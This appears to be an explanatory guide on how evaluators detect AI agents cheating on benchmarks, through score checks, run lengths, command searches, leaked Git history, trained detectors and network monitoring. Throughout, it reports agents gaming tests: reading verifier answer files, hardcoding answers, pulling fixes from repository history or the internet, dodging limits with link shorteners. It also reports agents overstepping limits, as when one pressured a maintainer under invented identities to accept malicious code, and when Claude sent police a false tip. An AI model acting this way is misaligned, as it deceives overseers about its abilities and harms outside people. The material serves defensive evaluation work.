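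A high score can't reveal an exploit on a pass-or-fail task, because a successful exploit and an honest solution both score 1. For HCAST, METR therefore used an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to flag runs, and then read the flagged runs. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs. A high pass rate across many such tasks can still be suspicious, but it doesn't show evaluators which runs to read.

METR found o3 cheating on RE-Bench at more than 43 times the rate on HCAST. METR suggests that o3 could see the full scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have put the idea of cheating into the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different. Part of the gap may come from how METR looked for cheating, since it read every run in the affected RE-Bench groups but relied on a judge to pick out runs on HCAST.

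### Did o3 cheat in 30% of its runs?

*Fake Scores, Real Consequences* wrongly says that METR found o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating in "30%+ of evaluation runs". The 30.4% figure covers only o3 on RE-Bench. In the o3 system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI summarises METR's earlier finding of cheating in roughly 1% of all task attempts. On one RE-Bench kernel task, METR detected successful tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts.

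An overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. With nine HCAST tasks for every RE-Bench task, METR's two rates would average about 3.7%. The figures describe an earlier version of o3, although METR saw similar results with the released version. METR did not measure the overall rate for other models in that study. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness.

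Shetty and Jain (2025) found that o3's exploits passed the correctness tests on up to 30% of tasks in GSO, a benchmark in which agents make existing software faster. Both this figure and METR's come from benchmarks that reward agents for improving a measured quantity, and neither is a good estimate for ordinary coding tasks.

### What the high-score check missed

METR compared its two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). For this test, it counted only the exploits that the high-score check found directly, without reading every run in the affected task groups.

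| | Judge flagged it | Judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| High-score check flagged it | 2 | 1 |
| High-score check missed it | 2 | Unknown |

Together, the high-score check and the judge found five exploits. The check found three of them and the judge found four. Both also flagged many honest runs, so METR uses them only to choose which runs a person should read.

A high-score check can't find an exploit that fails, and it will often miss one that succeeds only modestly. On GSO, 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests, but the benchmark also requires a solution to achieve at least 95% of the human developers' speed-up. As Shetty and Jain raised the required speed-up, the share of exploits fell, because most relied on crude tricks that gained too little speed. Reading only the fastest solutions would therefore miss many exploits. This matters less for a leaderboard,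 since failed exploits don't raise a score, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how often a model tries to cheat.

### Estimating the exploits that nobody found

A method from ecology called capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of the number missing from the table's empty cell. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

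In METR's comparison, the high-score check is the first catch and the judge is the second. The judge found two of the three exploits that the high-score check had found, which suggests it finds about two-thirds of all exploits. It found four altogether, so the estimated total is six, one more than METR saw. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the size of their overlap, which here gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

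With numbers this small, one run can change the answer completely. Suppose each method still found the same number of exploits but the overlap was different:

| Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The formula also assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to notice an exploit when its score is high. That is doubtful here, because a blatant exploit, such as a replaced timer, tends to produce an extreme score and leave obvious evidence in the trajectory. This overlap makes the estimate too low. If the two methods tended to find different sorts of exploit, the estimate would be too high. Both methods could also miss exploits that raise the score slightly and look like ordinary code, however many there were. The estimate of six is a useful illustration, but it isn't reliable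 enough to publish as the number of exploits in those runs. METR concluded more cautiously that its counts might be significant underestimates.

### When an implausible score is real

A rule that rejected every surprising score would also reject real advances. One of the KernelBench tasks that Lange and colleagues examined multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch reference wastes time multiplying by the zeros. An agent's kernel instead multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry and ran 51 times as fast. Lange and colleagues list it among the "cheating" kernels, but it computes the right answer for any input. The speed-up over the reference is real, though the reference was a poor choice.

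Another task includes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list contains only one number, so its share is always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The agent's kernel used that constant and ran 124 times as fast as the reference. No test could reject this answer, because it is correct. But the result is no evidence that the agent can write a fast version of the earlier steps, which were the point of the task.

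KernelBench's tenfold threshold would flag both kernels, along with one that returned stale memory, but each needs a different response. The evaluator should discard the stale-memory run, compare the diagonal-matrix kernel with a better reference, and repair or drop the softmax task. Evaluators can only tell these cases apart by reading the code, and METR warns that this often takes specialist knowledge because a clever optimisation and a brittle trick can look alike.

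A surprising result can also hold up when checked. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for o3 was about an hour and a half, longer than METR had projected from earlier models, even though METR had scored every successful exploit it detected as zero.

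## What do run length, time and token counts reveal?

On a pass-or-fail task, an exploit and an honest solution get the same score, but the runs often differ in length. Fixing a bug usually means finding the right code, reading it, changing it and running some tests. An agent that copies the answer can skip most of that. Harnesses usually record each run's duration, number of tool calls and number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so unusually short passing runs are easy to find.

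### Eight tool calls or two

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether 13 models take shortcuts in tasks that they could complete honestly. One task supplies a 50-megabyte log from a software service and asks for the IDs of all entries that meet certain conditions. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the list. In one run, o3 used two tool calls to list the task's folders, find a file of precomputed IDs that belonged to the verifier, and copy the IDs into its answer. The IDs were correct, so the run passed. After Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

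Thaman's monitor caught the exploit because it flags any attempt to read that folder. An evaluator who didn't know the folder was exposed would have had no such rule, but could still have noticed a passing run that made a quarter of the usual number of calls.

Honest passes took a median of 12 tool calls on the benchmark's standard tasks and 23 on its hard versions, which have more data and tighter limits but offer the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A length check might work best where exploits are most common, because harder tasks lengthen the honest route but not the shortcut. This is a guess, because Thaman reports typical lengths for honest passes but not for exploits.

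### Comparing like with like

A run that is short for one task can be normal for another. In *AgentCompass*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an evaluation toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory to run several models on eight benchmarks. Qwen3.5 averaged about 4 steps on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, and 59 on SWE-bench Pro. A pass in four steps is therefore worth checking on SWE-bench Pro but not on SciCode.

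Token counts also depend on the harness. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in a harness called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Pooling the two would make ordinary Terminus 2 runs look suspiciously short.

Passing runs should also be compared only with other passing runs, because failing agents often keep going until they hit a limit. On one SWE-Marathon task, passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing runs 9.0 million, though on another task the medians were almost equal (18.5 and 19.5 million). The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern in its transcripts of hacking tasks. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes. The harness ended a run as soon as the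 agent submitted the right answer, so short successful runs were expected.

Token counts exaggerate differences in run length because many harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. In SWE-Marathon, text written by the model made up only about 0.5% of all tokens. If each step adds one unit of text, a 4-step run processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units and a 38-step run processes 741, so a run with about a tenth of the steps uses about a seventieth of the tokens. Tool call counts are easier to interpret, especially if the harness sometimes summarises old messages.

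Time is a noisier measure, because a busy model provider or a slow container can lengthen any run. But it can expose a skipped computation that a count of tool calls would miss. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train and evaluate a small model, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file. Training a model and making up its results can each take a single tool call, but training normally takes longer.

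### A worked example

Suppose seven runs by one model, on the same task and in the same harness, all pass, using 30, 34, 38, 42, 47, 55 and 4 tool calls. The 4-call run looks odd, and we can measure how unusual it is with a short calculation.

The first step is to take the natural logarithm of each count, so that half the usual length is as far from normal as twice the usual length. The next is to find the median, which is the logarithm of 38, and each run's distance from it.

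| Tool calls | Logarithm | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 2.251 |
| 30 | 3.401 | 0.236 |
| 34 | 3.526 | 0.111 |
| 38 | 3.638 | 0 |
| 42 | 3.738 | 0.100 |
| 47 | 3.850 | 0.213 |
| 55 | 4.007 | 0.370 |

The median of the seven distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.213. A single extreme run hardly affects this measure of spread. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.315, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The short run is 2.251 / 0.315 = 7.1 of these units below the median, while the 55-call run is 1.2 above it. With a cutoff of 3.5, the check would flag passes with fewer than 13 calls or more than 114.

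The ordinary mean and standard deviation would miss the short run, because it pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation so much that it ends up only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. No value in a set of seven can be more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond three could never flag a run. Using the median and robust standard deviation without taking logarithms would also miss the 4-call run, which is 2.9 robust standard deviations below the median on the raw counts. Even a run with no calls would be only 3.2 below.

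The calculation fails if more than half the runs have exactly the same length, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. A ratio to the median works better in that case. The calculation also fails if most of the runs use the same exploit, because the exploit then sets the median and the honest runs look unusual. This can happen, as METR found when o3 cheated in every run of one task. The evaluator then needs an outside comparison, such as the number of steps in an honest run by another model.

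### Runs that are too long, or that stop together

Unusual lengths can also expose faults in the harness, in failing runs as well as passing ones.

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A pass after the time limit | The harness did not enforce the limit, someone changed it, or the clock includes waiting time | The settings and timestamps |
| Many runs stop at the same step | A step or token limit, a repeated crash, or a model that keeps refusing | The last few messages |
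| A run ends before any tool call | The harness or environment crashed, or the model refused or sent an empty reply | Whether the model produced any tokens |

A pass after the time limit points most directly to a harness or configuration fault, because the agent normally has no control over the limit. Thaman allowed 15 minutes and counted anything longer as a failure, so a 20-minute pass there would indicate a fault. Sometimes the longer limit is deliberate. Chen and colleagues disclose that they allowed 24 times the usual limit on SkillsBench and 10 times on PinchBench, another set of agent tasks, which makes the scores hard to compare with results under the original limits. At least one leaderboard submission also ran with altered time limits.

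Runs that stop at the same step are more ambiguous. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, about 30% of the transcripts from one model, called B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and B4 usually sent them through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness kept prompting it to continue until the run reached a limit, and the near-identical messages probably used up the token budget at about the same rate each time. The harness wasn't broken in the usual sense, but the institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 was able to solve those hacking tasks.

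A failed run that ends before any tool call is usually best treated as a harness fault until someone has checked it. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs and found that in 141 of them (19%), the harness or environment had crashed before the agent took a step. They left these out of their analysis of why agents fail. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends looking for such problems before scoring, with checks for hard errors, early refusals and failed logins.

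A pass without any work is more alarming, because an agent that does nothing might pass too. The UK AI Security Institute looked for transcripts with fewer than two model messages, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken verifier, and found none.

Very long runs often contain loops. One Terminus 2 run in SWE-Marathon made 877 identical tool calls in a row. The agent may have been stuck, but a tool that returns nothing useful can produce the same pattern, so it helps to read the tool's output before blaming the model.

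### How well does length work on its own?

There are very few measurements of how well length alone separates exploits from honest runs. The closest is in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), which warns that a classifier could partly tell its exploit examples from its honest ones by length. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote these examples, about a thousand coding answers in all. The median was 805 words for answers with exploits and about 1,080 for honest ones. However, the researchers had set length targets for the answers, and none involved tool calls. The results give no true-positive or false-positive rate for real agent runs.

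In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector on full tool calls and terminal output. It scored only 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length alone would probably be a weak signal on those tasks, since a count contains much less information.

Exploits can take a long time, because an agent may try the honest route first or spend many steps studying the verifier. In the results from Chen and colleagues, the models that cheated more didn't have shorter runs. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 100 steps, and 22% of its passes contained suspected cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 39 steps, with suspected cheating in 4% of its passes. The comparison shows that a low average length is no sign of a dishonest model. It doesn't show how long the exploits were, because the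 averages cover all of each model's runs and "suspected" includes actions that may not have affected the result.

A shortcut can also be hard to detect from the total number of calls in a long task. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven, and exploits became much more common in chains of five. If each of five tasks normally takes eight calls and the agent finishes one in two calls by cheating, the total falls from 40 to 34, which was an ordinary count in the worked example. Counting calls separately for each task would make the shortcut easier to see.

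Honest runs can also be very short. On SWE-Marathon, 10.2% of 1,300 runs submitted work that clearly tried to bypass the verifier, but none of those runs passed. The researchers' audit found no dishonest passes, so by that audit, a check for short passes would have produced only false alarms.

### Fast, slow and careless passes

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks by agents that all used the OpenHands harness. It combines other passing runs on a task into a map of routes that worked, then scores each run on how closely it follows those routes and whether the agent explores, edits and tests in a sensible order. It rated 10.7% of the passes "Lucky", meaning the agent passed after a poor process.

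The shortest group of these runs, 19 in all, averaged 3.2 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them, typically by finding the fault, changing the code and stopping without a test. Another 42 runs passed by trial and error, averaging 35.6 steps and wasting more than half of those steps. A lucky pass isn't an exploit, and 15 of the 122 were valid solutions that took an unusual route.

A length check can't show whether a three-step fix came from skill or memory. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test for the memorised fixes that OpenAI found on this benchmark, so some of Opus 4.6's quick passes could be due to contamination.

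Their most detailed example also shows how easily a length check can fail. They describe five passing runs by different models on one task from Requests, a Python library for web connections. The runs took 4, 6, 11, 28 and 34 steps, and the one with 11 got the highest rating. The lengths vary so much that the 4-step run is only 0.7 robust standard deviations below the median, and a check with a cutoff of 3.5 would flag none of the runs. Comparing runs by a single model would probably narrow the spread.

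According to Sahoo and colleagues, the agent never changed the library's code in two of those five runs: GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 made no edit in 34 steps. Both runs passed. If the descriptions are right, the verifier accepted unrepaired code, and a null agent might pass this task too. AgentLens may instead have missed a change made through the shell, which the submitted patches would show.

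## Which commands, file reads and connections reveal a shortcut?

A passing run with only four tool calls is suspicious, and the trajectory shows what those calls did. Evaluators can search it for text that often accompanies a shortcut, such as the path of an answer file or the web address of the original fix. The search is easy to write, but the matches are harder to interpret because honest agents run many of the same commands.

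### Four patterns and their honest lookalikes

| Shortcut | Text to search for | Honest behaviour that looks the same | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading later repository history | `git log --all`, or `git show` with a commit's identifier | Reading earlier commits to see when a bug appeared | Whether the output includes commits made after the task's starting point |
| Opening test or answer files | The path of the verifier's folder, or file names containing "solution" or "expected" | Reading the project's own tests to learn how the code should behave | Whether the task allows the agent to use that file |
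| Editing tests | Changes to test files, or deletions | Adding a test for the bug, or clearing away temporary files | Whether the change could affect the verdict |
| Fetching the original fix | `gh pr list`, `git clone`, `curl` or `pip install` with the project's name | Installing a package or reading documentation | What the agent downloaded, and whether it used it |

Git, which most software projects use to track changes, records each set of changes as a commit. The command `git log` lists the commits that led to the current version, and adding `--all` includes commits on other branches. Developers often read old commits, so it's better to search the output of Git commands than the commands themselves. A commit dated after the task's starting point is a warning sign, whichever command displayed it. Dates can be misleading because developers sometimes rewrite a project's history, but a Git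 command can check exactly whether one commit came before another.

Searches for answer files work best when the evaluator knows the exact path, as Thaman did. A search for the word "test" would flag almost every coding run, because agents normally read and run a project's tests while repairing it.

The order of an agent's commands can help show whether it downloaded the answer. Superconductor, a software company, found this shortcut in 12 of its benchmark runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. In its logs, an agent used `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, to read the bug report, search related issues and then list the project's pull requests (proposed changes). Reading the bug report is innocent on its own, but going on to list the same project's pull requests is much stronger evidence that the agent was looking for the answer.

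### The SWE-bench history leak

Each SWE-bench container holds a copy of the project's repository, set back to the commit before the fix. The fix itself is in the project's later history. The benchmark's builders wrote a cleanup step to hide that history and believed it was sufficient.

Setting a repository back to an earlier commit doesn't delete the later ones. Git keeps a commit as long as something still refers to it, such as another branch, a tag (a name attached to a release) or the reflog (a local record of which commits the repository has been set to). The cleanup removed the link to GitHub but left some of these references, so an agent that ran `git log --all` could see commits from after the starting point, sometimes including the fix.

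Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the problem on SWE-bench's GitHub page on 3 September 2025, under the title *Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation*. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in version 5.2.4 of pytest, a Python testing tool. The model searched the history, found that later versions had fixed the bug, and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

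SWE-bench had been public for almost two years by then. Its team said they had read many trajectories and that only recent models seemed to use the loophole. One member suggested that newer models might have learned to do this in the last stages of training, which reward models for passing tests. A weaker agent that never looks at other branches gets the same score with or without the leak. Finding no sign of the loophole in older models' logs is therefore weak evidence that newer models won't use it.

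The team also said that the problem affected only a tiny fraction of runs and didn't change the overall trends. That may well be right, but the estimate was based on what the team called a quick preliminary search, and they had no automatic way to check the existing trajectories.

New containers without the later commits fixed the benchmark, but only for people who switched to them. The developers of IQuest-Coder, a coding model, later had to correct a score because they had used the old containers.

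Superconductor's cleanup keeps the Git history up to the starting commit, so agents can still use it to investigate a bug. It then removes every remote link and every other branch or tag, and empties the reflog. It deletes the leftover commits last, because Git won't delete a commit while something still refers to it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further and gives the agent a new repository with a single commit, restoring the original history only for scoring.

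Builders can test a cleanup without running an agent. They know the identifier of the commit that fixed the bug, so they can use one Git command per task to check whether that commit still exists in the container. This check would miss a copy of the fix stored under another identifier, so it's also worth listing all remaining commits and looking for any made after the starting point.

ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve later found the same fault in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose containers included the full history. Most models did not use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed.

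### New routes during training

Removing the repository's history doesn't stop an agent from getting the fix another way. The technical report for Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026), a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this problem during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The team had already removed remote links, branches and tags from the repositories. Later in training, agents began to reconnect the repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to download the project again with `git clone` or `curl`.

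The team responded with a text rule that blocks any tool call containing both a link to the repository and a keyword for network access, such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and shows the agent the reason. Matching either term alone would produce too many false alarms, since `git` appears in most coding runs and a project's web address appears throughout its documentation.

The rule could block a legitimate call, such as one that adds a documentation link and saves the change with `git` in the same step. It would also miss an agent that uses `pip` to install the corrected version of the library, as o3 did in CAISI's tests, because that command doesn't have to contain a link. Evaluators can also run the rule on saved trajectories, where a false alarm only means that someone has to read the run.

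### Test edits, held-out tests and judges

Each rule so far looks for one known action. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a rule of this kind with two other checks on 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers made cheating easy by letting each agent read or change every file in its folder, which held the problem, a file for its solution, test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. They secretly held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

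One check flagged any change to the test files, including deletion. A second flagged solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The third was an LLM judge, which in this study read only the problem and the final solution, not the trajectory. The researchers applied all three to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

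The file check flagged six runs, all by Gemini, and none was a false pass. In five, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it removed the time limit from the script after a failed run. Gabor and colleagues count that edit as reward hacking, but the submitted solution was correct and also passed with the original script.

The file check also can't detect hardcoding, where an agent writes the expected answers for particular inputs into its solution. Hardcoding was the most common exploit in the study, and an agent only needs to read the test file to do it.

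Held-out tests are better suited to hardcoding, because the agent hasn't seen those inputs. They flagged 14 solutions:

| What the solution did | Number |
|---|---|
| Used an exploit | 7 |
| Used a partial method that works on only some inputs | 3 |
| Used a correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

The last four were honest attempts, and each failed only one held-out test. The held-out tests also missed three partial solutions by Claude, which passed every test because the problem's test cases were too narrow. In other runs, Claude hardcoded so few answers that it failed even the visible tests. Those runs didn't raise its score, but anyone counting attempts to cheat would want to include them.

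The judges did best. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 flagged one honest solution and missed no known exploits. GPT-4.1 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known mistakes. However, the comparison included only 12 exploits, and the researchers checked only a sample of the unflagged runs, so all three checks may have missed some exploits. A judge that reads only the solution also can't detect an edited test script, so the much cheaper file check is still useful.

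Short contest programs are probably easy for a judge to assess. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench* found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the tasks are more complex.

The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers that meets a certain condition should be correct, but for one input the test accepts only (20250126, 1), which nobody could guess. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems (44%), compared with 0.7% of the clear ones. Several hardcoded solutions to one task may mean that the task is broken. The judges were also less reliable on these problems. GPT-5 wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two exploits, partly because it couldn't tell that the tests were wrong.

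### A small detector trained on whole runs

A text search finds only the patterns someone has listed. Belenky and colleagues instead trained a small model to recognize signs of an exploit from examples. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of command-line runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It contains 3,632 runs in which an agent was told to cheat and passed with an exploit, and 2,352 in which an agent was not told to cheat and solved the task legitimately. It also includes runs in which an agent was told to cheat but solved the task legitimately or failed.

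The detector first uses an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, to represent each run as a point with 128 coordinates. The training runs were labelled by whether they passed, whether they used an exploit, and whether the agent had been told to cheat. Training moved the points for runs with the same labels closer together and those for runs with different labels further apart. A simple classifier then learned which region contained the exploits. The encoder is small by current standards, with about 14 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and training took 15 hours on a laptop.

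Belenky and colleagues tested the detector on 690 runs from tasks not used to train it. The detector scores each run and flags those above a threshold the evaluator chooses. Here they set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the runs without exploits.

| What the detector could read | Share of exploits caught |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs | 83% |
| Tool calls and outputs only, after training with the reasoning | 9% |
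| Tool calls and outputs only, in training and testing | 23% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 passing runs with 20 exploits, the detector would catch about 17 exploits with the reasoning and about 5 without it. In both cases it would also flag 49 honest runs.

How the small detector compares with LLM judges also depends on what information they are given. On 442 of the test runs, the detector caught 91% of the exploits at a 5% false-positive rate, while GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 costs about a cent per run and their detector about a ten-thousandth of that. But when the judges in the original Terminal-Wrench study were given only actions and outputs, they still caught 44%, nearly twice as many as the detector trained on the same kind of information. The tool calls evidently contain evidence that the small model didn't learn to use.

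The agents' choice of commands partly explains the low figure. Without the reasoning, the detector mostly caught agents that inspected the verifier openly, for example by using `find` to look for files with "check" or "verify" in their names, or by searching a program's text for the word "secret". It mostly missed agents that used `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, the everyday commands for listing, reading and searching files. A handwritten list of suspicious commands would probably miss them too.

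Using both detectors together helped very little. In a smaller test with 167 exploits, the detector without reasoning caught only seven that the full version had missed, and it wrongly flagged 43 runs that the full version had cleared.

### Leaked instructions in the data

The agents in the exploit runs had been told to cheat, and in the original runs this instruction was visible at the start. A classifier that only counted the words in the first two actions could therefore separate exploits from honest runs almost perfectly, without learning anything about how agents cheat.

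Terminal-Wrench also includes a cleaned version, in which a model removed the instruction and rewrote the agent's messages to hide any mention of it. Some mentions survived, including one agent calling itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Belenky and colleagues searched for such phrases and used another model to find the rest. They flagged and dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 exploit runs (34.3%).

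The filter flagged almost none of the runs in which agents were told to cheat but didn't use an exploit, even though these agents had the same kind of instruction as those that did. Belenky and colleagues had tuned the filter on those runs, assuming that the runs seldom mentioned the instruction, but they didn't check a sample by hand. GPT-5.4 gave such runs a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for runs by agents that had never been told to cheat. Belenky and colleagues attribute the high score to traces of the instruction that remained in the agents' reasoning.

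Those traces can't account for all of the detector's success, because it also had to distinguish the exploits from these runs. Including these runs made the test harder and lowered the result from 91% to 83%. The cleaning may have left another clue. A model had rewritten the messages in the exploit runs but not in the others, so the detector could have learned to recognise the rewriting. Either clue would inflate the result with reasoning more than the result without it. An evaluator should expect less than 83% on ordinary runs, where nobody has told the agent to cheat or edited its messages.

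In a further test, Belenky and colleagues had a model rewrite the reasoning in 30 exploits that the detector had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving the commands unchanged. Seven of the 30 then escaped detection.

To find where in a run the evidence lay, the researchers deleted one action at a time and measured how much the detector's score changed. In runs with exploits, about 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of the run. Agents typically inspected the verifier first, then built the exploit. A reviewer with little time would therefore do best to start at the beginning of a flagged run. This pattern may not hold for an agent that first tries to solve the task honestly and looks for a shortcut only after failing.

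### Unusual traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

Commands don't always show where data goes, because a short command can start a long program. A network monitor records connections, including their destinations and how much data they carry. In July 2026, a network-monitoring alarm exposed a serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

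One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those 10 runs, out of its total of 43. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

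The alarm worked, but it came late, since the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had connected to GitHub directly, the traffic would have looked much like the downloads that AISI had allowed. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring, and there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran.

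The review also found two faults in the evaluation. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour, although some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. One agent also left public messages on GitHub for others attempting the same challenge, with directions for using its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. AISI now plans to limit network access more closely, monitor evaluations as they run and check that the intended solution works.

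### Searching 481 million transcripts

Trajectories also contain network addresses, so evaluators can search for them after a run. Anthropic did this after discovering that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

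Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for this search and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

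The company then ran a much broader search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The scan cut the number of transcripts to review by about 98%, but millions of harmless ones still matched because a web address can appear in almost any coding task. A search this broad is useful mainly as a first filter.

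Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, which a search of old transcripts can't do. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

### A false tip to the police

Unexpected internet access is a useful warning sign only if the agent isn't supposed to be online. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

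One evaluation required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming it might have information. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

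An alarm for unfamiliar websites would have been useless here because the task was to visit them. Checking the type of request might have worked better. Browsers normally use GET requests to read pages and POST requests to submit forms, so evaluators could list every POST request to an outside site. They would still have to sort through harmless ones, since many sites also use POST for searches and for loading parts of a page.

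Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The police complained of a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip, but it is unclear from that complaint how much of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed.

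In other cases in Anthropic's report, Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits in its page-fetching tool. These services replace a web address with a short one that redirects to it. Any rule that checks only the address as written would miss such a link, including a search for a forbidden site's name and the Qwen team's rule for repository links. The monitor has to follow the redirect and check the final destination. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

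## Does the score hold when the answers are out of reach?

A log can show that an agent opened the original fix, but not whether the agent needed it to pass. Evaluators can check this with a paired test, in which they run the same agent on the same tasks twice, first with a suspected source of answers open and then with it closed. A lower score in the second run suggests that the agent was relying on that source.

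### Reading the difference

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks with internet access and again without it.

| | Passes without internet | Fails without internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with internet | 130 | 30 |
| Fails with internet | 10 | 30 |

The agent's score falls from 80% to 70% without internet access. Agents vary from run to run, so some results would change even if the evaluator changed nothing. Of the 40 tasks with different results, 30 went from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. If the internet made no difference, the 40 tasks would split roughly evenly, and the gap between the two groups would typically be about the square root of 40, or 6 tasks. Chance would rarely produce the actual gap of 20. This calculation requires the result for every task, not just the two total scores.

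Closing a source of answers also removes capabilities that agents use legitimately, such as package installation, which is why CAISI had left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified.

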